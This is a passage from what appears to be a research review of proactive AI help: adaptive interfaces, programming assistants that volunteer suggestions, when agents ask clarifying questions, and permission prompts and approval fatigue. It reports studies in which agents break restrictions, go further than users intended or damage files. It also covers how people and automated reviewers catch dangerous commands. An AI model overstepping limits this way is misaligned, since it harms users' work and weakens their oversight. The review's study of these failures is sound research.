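| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 | 84% | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Shneiderman was right that people feel less in control when they can't predict what an interface will do. On average, making the toolbar predictable raised the rating for control by 1.0 point, and making it more accurate raised it by 0.9 points. Only accuracy made people faster or more willing to use the toolbar. The random toolbar with 70% accuracy was also less frustrating than the predictable one with 50%. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more for satisfaction, but they concluded that designers should take accurate learning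 methods seriously, even if they are opaque.

The experiment tested only part of the objection. Participants did not rate their sense of control with an ordinary toolbar, so the results can't show whether adaptation reduces control. They could also ignore the extra toolbar, whereas people can't ignore a window that covers their work. Most importantly, Shneiderman was worried about people who are planning and exploring, but the participants were told which button to click, for at most five minutes at a time, so they had nothing to plan.

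### Programming assistants at work

Recent studies have mostly looked at assistants that volunteer suggestions to programmers. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as they did their own work. The researchers had added a feature to a code editor made by JetBrains, which employed two of them. The feature suggested code improvements when a developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction, rejected an edit the AI had proposed, or committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history).

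Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers of help that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an unclear instruction, and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers after declined edits, and one developer said these felt "like advertisement". Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial and software should wait for natural breaks in the work.

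This agrees with the laboratory research on interruptions, but the study does not isolate timing, because the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the software offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit it offered more help from an AI whose suggestion the developer had just rejected. Developers might have turned down the second offer whenever it came. A better test of timing would make the same offer at different times.

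In a survey at the end, 66% of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% considered them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Some wanted a review after every commit, while others found the offers too frequent. One complained that a supposed review only summarized the developer's own changes. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not collect the code, so they could not check whether it improved. They also had no comparison group working without the feature.

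The study's evidence on speed is hard to interpret. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion in chats that began with an unrequested offer, and 101 seconds in chats they started themselves. However, 42% of the suggestions in chats they started were example code that they had to adapt, compared with 15% in chats that began with an offer, where most suggestions were changes they could apply directly. These times also exclude suggestions that developers read and rejected, the cases in which unrequested help is most likely to waste time.

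Developers opened similar shares of offers throughout the five days, so novelty alone doesn't seem to explain the results. But the feature was in use on 18 computers on the first day and only 8 on the fifth. If the people who disliked the offers stopped using it first, the rates among those who remained could stay the same while the feature became less popular overall.

### Programming assistants in the laboratory

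In a laboratory study reported in *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also volunteered suggestions. The standard version of the second assistant made suggestions when the student had been idle for five seconds, at most once every 20 seconds. It also offered help immediately if the code produced an error. Students completed 12% to 18% more tasks with the assistants that volunteered help.

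Students didn't always like the assistants that helped them. One version waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20, and offered five at a time instead of three. It still increased the number of tasks students completed, but it halved their preference for unrequested help over ordinary chat.

The comparison also favored unrequested help because the assistants that volunteered suggestions could see the student's code. Students using the ordinary chat assistant had to copy their code into the chat or describe it. Some or all of the 12% to 18% difference could come from saving students this work. An assistant that could see the code but waited for a request might have done just as well.

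*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three programming assistants that used the same language model and the same basic instructions. Each of 18 computer science students worked on one small Python project with each assistant. The first assistant only answered requests. The second also sent messages and changed code unasked. The third did the same, but it also showed where it was working with its own cursor and let students start separate conversations about particular lines of code.

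| Average result | Only on request | Unrequested help | Unrequested help with a visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to read and act on a response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Students spent less time on each response when the assistant volunteered help, and several said they felt more efficient. But they did not finish their projects significantly sooner. They took about 17 minutes on average, and passed all the tests in 50 of the 54 projects. Perhaps spending less time on each response didn't save time overall because there were more responses. With only 18 people, the study may also have been too small to detect an improvement as large as the one Chen and colleagues found.

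The increase in disruption was much clearer. Students rated both assistants that volunteered help as significantly more disruptive than the one that waited. They rated the volunteering assistant with the visible cursor as less disruptive than the other, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some students said the cursor and separate conversations helped them follow what the assistant was doing.

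Pu and colleagues also recorded what happened after each of 398 unrequested interventions. Students used 53% and did not respond to 35%. The other 12% were disruptive, meaning that students stopped to look at them, found them unhelpful, and dismissed or undid them. Interventions worked best after a student had changed several lines or run the program. Long pauses were a poor signal, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Comments in the code also misled the assistant, because it treated them as instructions when some students had written them as notes to themselves.

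Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Pu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current models would make better suggestions, so the effects on output may now be larger. But an assistant that writes better code can still interrupt someone who is thinking.

### Predicting what programmers will accept

Companies usually can't see how much a suggestion helped, but they can record whether the user accepted it. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues (2023) studied how to use these records to decide which suggestions to show. Their method adapts Horvitz's threshold for acting to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that displays suggested code in gray when a programmer pauses.

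Showing a suggestion takes up some of the programmer's time whether or not it is useful, because they have to read it. If they accept it, they may still need to edit it. If they reject it, they have to write the code themselves. The software should show a suggestion only when the probability that the programmer will accept it is above

P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejecting − editing time after accepting).

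Suppose writing a piece of code takes 40 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 6, and editing an accepted one takes 10. If the programmer doesn't have to wait for the suggestion to appear, showing it saves time on average when the chance of acceptance is above 6 / (40 − 10), or 20%. At a 30% chance, the expected time with the suggestion is 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 40 = 37 seconds, which saves 3 seconds. At 10%, the expected time is 43 seconds, so the software should keep the suggestion hidden.

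Mozannar and colleagues could not apply the full formula because they could not estimate the times well. Their best model of checking time was only slightly better than always guessing the typical value. They instead predicted the probability that the programmer would accept a suggestion, and hid the suggestion if that probability was below a fixed threshold. One model made this decision from the existing code and the programmer's recent actions, before Copilot generated anything. If that model was too uncertain, Copilot generated the suggestion and a second model assessed it.

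They tested the method on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 169,000 suggestions in their normal work. It could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. With a less cautious setting, it could have hidden 53%, of which programmers had rejected 91%.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because programmers accepted only 22.5% of all suggestions in the test, which makes rejections easy to find. They had accepted 9% of the hidden suggestions, which is 4.6% of all suggestions and about a fifth of those they accepted. Hiding so many suggestions would raise the acceptance rate for the rest to about 38%. (The paper gives 45.6% because it subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6% of all suggestions.) Whether programmers would benefit depends on how much time the lost fifth would have saved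 them, which the records don't show.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers looked back at their sessions and labeled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Adding these labels to a model that predicts acceptance raised its accuracy from 62% to 84%. A programmer may therefore reject good code because it appeared at a bad time, and in a model that uses only the code as input, that rejection will count as evidence that the code was poor.

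### Why acceptance is a poor measure of benefit

A program can maximize acceptance by making safe, trivial suggestions. Suppose a one-line suggestion has a 90% chance of acceptance, saves 2 seconds of writing if accepted and takes 1 second to check. Its expected saving is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 seconds. A longer suggestion has only a 40% chance of acceptance, but it saves 60 seconds and takes 10 to check, so its expected saving is 0.4 × 60 − 10 = 14 seconds. A program that ranks suggestions by their chance of acceptance would choose the short one, even though the longer one saves more time on average.

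Mozannar and colleagues found a bias toward short suggestions in their own predictor. They had it rate pieces of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first word or symbol up to the whole solution. The whole solution would usually be the most useful suggestion. But when the predictor had been given at least one line of the solution, the piece it rated highest ended within the first fifth for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, that piece was only the first word or symbol. The predictor was trained on suggestions that Copilot had shown, so part of the bias may come from Copilot showing many short ones.

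People can also benefit from suggestions they reject, for example by taking an idea from one and writing their own version. And they may accept code that takes a long time to fix or contains an error they don't notice. GitHub found that similar filters raised Copilot's acceptance rate, but hiding suggestions that people are likely to reject can raise that rate even if nobody works faster. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledged that only a study of people using the filter could show whether it made them more productive.

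### Help with data analysis

In *Proactive VA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested unrequested help outside programming. Ten postgraduate students had 15 minutes to search a collection of social media messages for dangerous events, such as a fire or a shooting, using maps and charts. An agent offered help when a student paused for too long or kept repeating the same actions. If the student agreed, the agent operated the charts step by step and recorded what it found. It also compared the student's notes with the data and pointed out errors.

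The students each reported about four events and 11 details, and 95% of their reports were correct. In an earlier study, ten postgraduates doing the same task without the agent reported about two events and five details, with 78% correct. The differences are large, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. The agent also did part of the work, as students put an average of eight of its suggestions into their notes and added five notes of their own. The results suggest that people working with a capable agent find more, but an agent that waited for a request might have helped them just as much.

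Most students did not find the agent intrusive, and several wanted help sooner. The agent initially waited for a pause of three seconds, and six of the ten students shortened this to one second. One later changed it back because they had settled on a strategy and wanted less intervention. Another student complained that the agent understood what was needed but worked too fast to follow. Although the agent asked permission before starting, this student also wanted to be able to redirect it partway through.

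### Learning and long-term use

Help that works well at first can make people less capable later. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) reviews experiments in which menus that accurately predicted what people needed made them faster, but also less aware of features they had not used. People who had used the more accurate menus then did worse on new tasks. Someone who always finds the right command at the top of a menu has less reason to look through the rest of it.

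Something similar may happen with programming assistants. Half of the students in Pu and colleagues' experiment came to rely on the assistant to write code while they reviewed it. One noticed paying less attention to the assistant's code, and others worried that it would be hard to maintain or extend. Four students said they still felt in control overall, so people can feel in control without understanding the result.

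Studies of longer use provide little evidence on this. The Microsoft records cover real work but contain no measure of what programmers understood, and Kuo and colleagues' study lasted only five days. Gajos and colleagues describe a long-term study from 2002 in which people preferred a version of Word they had customized over the standard version, whose menus adapted automatically. But the customized version also showed far fewer buttons and commands, which could explain the preference.

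Findlater and Gajos suggest that designers should accept less learning in exchange for speed in programs people use only occasionally, but not in programs where people are supposed to become experts. Their example of a program that calls for expertise is a complex programming environment, and companies now offer some of the most active assistants in such environments.

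## Whether language model agents ask at the right moments

LookOut only had to detect one goal, and it had a single question to ask. A language model agent may be told to "fix the login problem" or "prepare the quarterly report", and nobody can list in advance everything the user might mean. The value-of-information method requires such a list, and Dong and colleagues tested it on tasks that supplied one. When a request is open-ended, the agent has to notice that information is missing before it can decide whether to ask for it.

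A wrong assumption can also do more damage than it did in LookOut, where the user could close an unwanted form at once. An agent may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works for 30 steps on a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work. But agents can also look for answers themselves. If last quarter's report is in the same folder, the agent can check which kind of quarter it used instead of asking the user.

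### Questions in ordinary use

The largest study of how often an agent asks in real work is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions and were less frequent. These were the most common reasons on each side:

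| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had got stuck or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
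| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. Claude itself classified the sessions, and the researchers could not check its classifications because privacy rules kept them from reading the sessions.

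The rise is weak evidence of good judgment, because complex tasks contain more things to be unsure about. If a complex task has ten unclear points and a simple one has two, an agent that asks twice as often on the complex task is asking about a smaller share of its unclear points. People most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, which suggests that Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that information first. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so catching wrong assumptions seems to fall partly on people who have learned to watch for them.

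### Removing details on purpose

Researchers remove some details from complete tasks and test whether agents notice that they are missing, because usage records don't show what the agent should have asked.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write vaguer versions of 500 detailed reports of software faults. They gave agents one version or the other and recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns. When told only that it could ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the vague reports and 8% of the complete ones. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked on 82% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest encouragement, asked on more than 90% of both kinds, so its questions did not indicate whether a report was missing information.

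In a separate test, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, and another language model with the complete report played the user. Asking raised the number of faults that agents fixed by up to 74% compared with working silently from the vague report. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults as it did with the complete report, and Llama 3.1 fixed 54% as many. The better agents could use answers well, but often didn't ask unless required to. The vague reports lacked the complete reports' error messages and code samples, so the gaps should have been easy to notice.

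In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. Each of their 300 tasks had three to five gaps. For example, one database question was about "quick pit stops" but did not define "quick". Agents could not guess the missing information, but could ask a simulated colleague for it. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

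| Model and type of task | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
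| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents' judgment look worse than it was, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that notices each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, will find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The simulated colleague also answered "irrelevant question" unless the agent asked about a specific gap, whereas a real colleague would often understand a clumsy question. Even with these allowances, missing around two thirds of the gaps in software tasks is a poor result.

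Newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of runs on information-finding tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. The rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

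Even a relevant question may not help if the user doesn't know the answer. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent should have looked at the website first and told the user what was available.

Agents do better when their instructions tell them to settle the requirements before starting. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Agents had to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, and its software passed every check in 67 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84%, and its software passed every check in 63. Deciding whether to ask was the main difficulty in the other experiments, and these agents did not have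 to do it.

### The gaps that don't stop an agent

Whether an agent asks depends on what information the task leaves out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the restrictions (such as a ban on opening protected files) from 48 tasks. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input.

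| What was missing | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

An agent that hasn't been given a goal soon gets stuck and may then ask, but one that doesn't know about a restriction can carry on, and it finishes as often as it would with complete instructions. It seldom asks questions, so answering them would hardly help. In Horvitz's terms, the agents were least likely to ask when acting wrongly could do the most harm.

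Some of these violations were unavoidable because nobody had told the agent about the rule. In a fairer version of the test, the request mentioned restrictions but left their scope unclear. Agents obeyed them in only 47% of those runs, and answers to their questions would have raised the share of runs in which they did both from 34% to just 37%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly reports that agents given vague instructions for running computer systems acted on the wrong target or went further than the user intended.

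Nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, so the last column assumes that an agent that asked anything would have done as well as it did with the complete task. This is optimistic if the agent asked about only one of several gaps. The models asked in 27% of runs on incomplete tasks with the NullClaw harness, compared with 9% to 11% with the other three. Whether an agent asks therefore depends partly on product design, and results from one harness may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in another.

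Agents also shouldn't ask about every gap in a request. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted gaps by running agents on the incomplete tasks and comparing the results. Some gaps made the agents fail, some led to different results on different runs, and some made no difference. Asking about the last kind has no value, however vague the request looks. Disagreement between attempts can also be misleading when used alone to decide whether to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), a method that asks when several draft programs behave differently asks many unnecessary questions, while coding agents that decide for themselves often miss necessary ones.

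### Early and late answers

Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer depends on when an agent receives it. They gave agents tasks with a missing detail, did not let them ask for it, and supplied it at a chosen point. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal, short tool tasks | Missing input, short tool tasks | Missing goal, software repair |
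|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the short tool tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. By 30% of the way through, learning it added only 10 points, so three quarters of its value had gone. The researchers explain this with a simple bound:

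V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

V(t) is the value of an answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If 75% of those actions depended on it, the answer is worth at most a quarter of its original value.

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo its earlier actions. An agent can't undo a sent message, but it can undo most code changes, which may be why late answers remained useful in software repair. In Gulati and colleagues' software results, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than no answer for every kind of missing detail, which contradicts the claim in their summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each column.

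The researchers then let three models ask questions freely in 100 sessions each, on tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that none of the models asked at the best time. But learning the goal made no clear difference at any point in the company tasks, so the evidence that these questions came too late comes from other kinds of task.

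An agent can't ask every useful question at the start, because some gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible compromise is to read the relevant files first and ask before changing anything. The Claude Sonnet models did roughly this in experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked around four questions, while Qwen 3 Coder asked around six straight away and learned only slightly more.

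### Users who never get tired

In nearly all these experiments, a language model played the user. To test how realistic such users are, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course when the agent made a mistake, where real people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found simulated users unreliable, with results that depended on which model played the user, though it used the same set of tasks and only one agent model.

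Experiments with simulated users probably overstate what agents gain by asking. A real person may misremember the answer, give only part of it, or be unavailable. Simulated users also have no other work to interrupt, so success rates measured with them don't account for the harm of badly timed questions. An agent that finishes the task after ten questions scores the same as one that finishes after two, unless the researchers penalize each question.

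### Training agents to ask

Training can repeat this mistake if it rewards an agent only for finishing tasks. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added penalties for burdensome questions. The agent earned up to 1 point for finishing a task. It lost 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that would require the user to do research. With these numbers, a question that requires research is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

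The researchers trained a model to find the parts of a program that needed changing, using simulated users with varied preferences. Before training, it asked about roughly 50% of vague requests. After training, it asked about all of them, while still asking about few of the precise ones. A version trained only on task success, without the full method's penalties, found the right code about equally well (scoring 56.8, against 56.3 for the full method). But only 42% of its sessions demanded little effort from the simulated user, compared with 76% for the full method.

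The agent lost nothing by asking an easy question, meaning one whose answer was in the full task description. Asking ten was no worse for the agent than asking one, although ten would annoy most people. The trained model didn't exploit this much with simulated users, averaging 1.2 questions per session.

Sun and colleagues also tested the model with 33 people who had programming experience, which few studies of this kind do. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases. Its average overall rating was 3.75, up from 3.45 before training, although the share of problems it solved rose only from 70% to 71%. Some participants complained that questions were generic or excessive, and said the agent went in circles when they didn't have the details it requested. Participants could see the full problem description and the correct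 fix, which made questions much easier to answer than they would be at work.

Other researchers have trained agents to ask more selectively. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains agents using measurements of which missing details affect success in software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask according to a question's value. Its agent asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions about information that was actually missing. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one type of task also helped with the other. Models therefore seem able to learn when to ask, if the reward accounts for the burden a question places on the user.

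### Remembering how someone wants to be consulted

People disagree about how much an agent should ask, and the same person may want it to ask more at some times than at others. Someone might let an agent reschedule work meetings without asking but want to approve every message to their family. Horvitz's last two principles were that software should remember recent interactions and keep learning about its user.

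*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents' memory systems can learn users' preferences from their reactions. It used four simulated users based on characters from television comedies. Each had 14 preferences about matters such as how much the agent should do alone and how it should ask for information, and a preference could differ between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users never stated their preferences outright, but reacted when the agent got them wrong. Five of each user's preferences changed during that time.

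An agent with no memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely better than random choice at 45.2%. Three systems that store past conversations and search them for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. The figure rose to 59.2% only when the agent had a plain file of notes that it read in full each time.

The search systems failed because they retrieved text on similar subjects. One user had objected to an unrequested reminder. When the agent later had to decide whether to send another, one system retrieved the reminder but not the objection. In a sample of cases, the three systems supplied a relevant preference 7 times out of 334, while the notes file did so 60 times out of 111.

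The notes had a different fault in that they led the agent to apply preferences too widely. For example, a user asked the agent to handle one thing at a time in a personal matter, and it then did the same at work, where the user wanted related topics organized together. When preferences differed between work and personal life, the agent got both right only 14% of the time with the notes, compared with 22% with no memory.

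When the researchers told the agents the right setting, the agents selected it at least 96% of the time. This is a good argument for letting people state their preferences directly, as Lumière's volume control did, instead of waiting for an agent to infer them from complaints. But even after selecting correctly, the agents complied with five of the settings only 60% of the time. Two of these five required gathering information from the user step by step or in a structured way, and with those the agents mostly asked too little and guessed the rest.

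## Permission prompts in agents that use tools

A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse a specific action that the software proposes, while a clarifying question asks what the user wants. Suppose a developer tells an agent to tidy up a project. If the agent asks, "Do you still need the old tests?", either answer can change what it does next. If it asks, "May I delete the folder of old tests?", it has already chosen to delete them, and if the user says yes, the prompt has only delayed the deletion.

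A permission prompt helps mainly when the user refuses. It is worth showing if refusals prevent more harm than the interruptions cause, including interruptions that end in approval. The harm prevented depends on how often the agent proposes something the user doesn't want, how often the user notices, and how much damage the action would do.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) and that users approved 97.1% of the requests. The Kiro figures cover one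 week and only the command-line version.

An approval rate can't show whether users are paying attention. At a rate of 97%, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts. Those 30 may have been the only unwanted actions the agent proposed, or it may have proposed 200 and users approved the other 170.

Most of the actions that users are asked to approve are probably safe, since automated reviewers, which don't get tired, also approve nearly everything. OpenAI lets a second model review certain actions of its programming agent, Codex, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. A careful person might approve about as many, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness.

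Anthropic's best hint that users approve permission requests without paying attention is that they reject only 3% of them, compared with 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. People probably do read plans more closely, since a plan describes a whole piece of work and arrives before the agent has changed anything. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan is a way of editing it, much like answering a clarifying question. According to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, a user who doesn't accept a plan can keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how many plans were dangerous.

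### How often people catch a dangerous command

To test whether people notice a dangerous permission request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Each of the 1,053 cases is therefore one decision by a different tester.

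Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's automated reviewer, a model that classifies actions as safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

The testers had little reason to be careful, since the projects weren't theirs and a mistake could not hurt them. Developers working on their own systems might catch more of the dangerous commands. Also, the company that makes the classifier judged these commands "clearly dangerous", and a classifier should do best on clear cases.

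In independent experiments, people caught far more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests. With a conventional prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused each action individually blocked 60% of those 7.

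But these participants only had to judge requests, and many of the requests were bad (half in the first experiment and 7 out of 18 in the second). In ordinary work, a dangerous request may turn up once in hundreds of harmless ones, while the user is thinking about something else. Anthropic's setup was closer to that, so its low figure may be the better guide to ordinary use, even if it is somewhat too low. Yan's measure is also imprecise. One of the 7 actions it counts as bad was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the participants approved and many travelers would want.

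The argument that an uncertain machine should defer to people depends heavily on the catch rate. In the earlier off-switch example (an 80% chance of 10 units of good and a 20% chance of 20 units of harm), acting alone was worth 4 and asking a person who never made mistakes was worth 8. If the person approves every good action but refuses only 13.6% of the harmful ones, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20, or about 4.5. The benefit of asking falls from 4 units to about 0.5, and the person still has to answer the prompt.

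### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who get through 50 prompts in a session may also click through prompts faster from the start.

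If fatigue is the cause, prompts about harmless actions make the important prompts less effective. Suppose reading 50 routine prompts takes only a few minutes but makes the user 12 percentage points less likely to stop a later command that would destroy 100 hours of work. The expected loss is 12 hours. LookOut's rule would not count this loss because it judges each message separately.

However, a small reduction in prompts may not restore people's attention. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% when they decided on all 18 actions themselves. With so few prompts, fatigue probably had no time to build up in either group.

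In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%).

Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful about approving actions. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none.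 Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without scrutiny. The survey relies on self-reports, and people may be reluctant to admit that they don't read prompts, so the true figures could be higher. The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspicious ones.

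In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. This warning complicates Horvitz's principle that software should keep learning from what users do. A program that observed 50 approvals could conclude that the user wanted all 50 actions, even if the user had read only the first few requests.

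Many people turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to permit almost anything. For Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with every tool approved. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found that full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% of new users' sessions to over 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more, so some of them had presumably switched from approving each step to watching the work.

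*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that missing or uninformed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. People who lose files are more likely to submit a report than people who don't, so these counts don't measure how often prompts fail.

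### What a prompt has to prevent

The data allow a rough calculation of whether prompts are worth their cost. Let q be the share of prompts that concern an unwanted action, d the share of those that the user refuses, c the cost of answering one prompt, and L the average loss from an unwanted action. Ignoring wanted actions that the user refuses by mistake, prompts are worth showing if

q × d × L > c, or L > c / (q × d).

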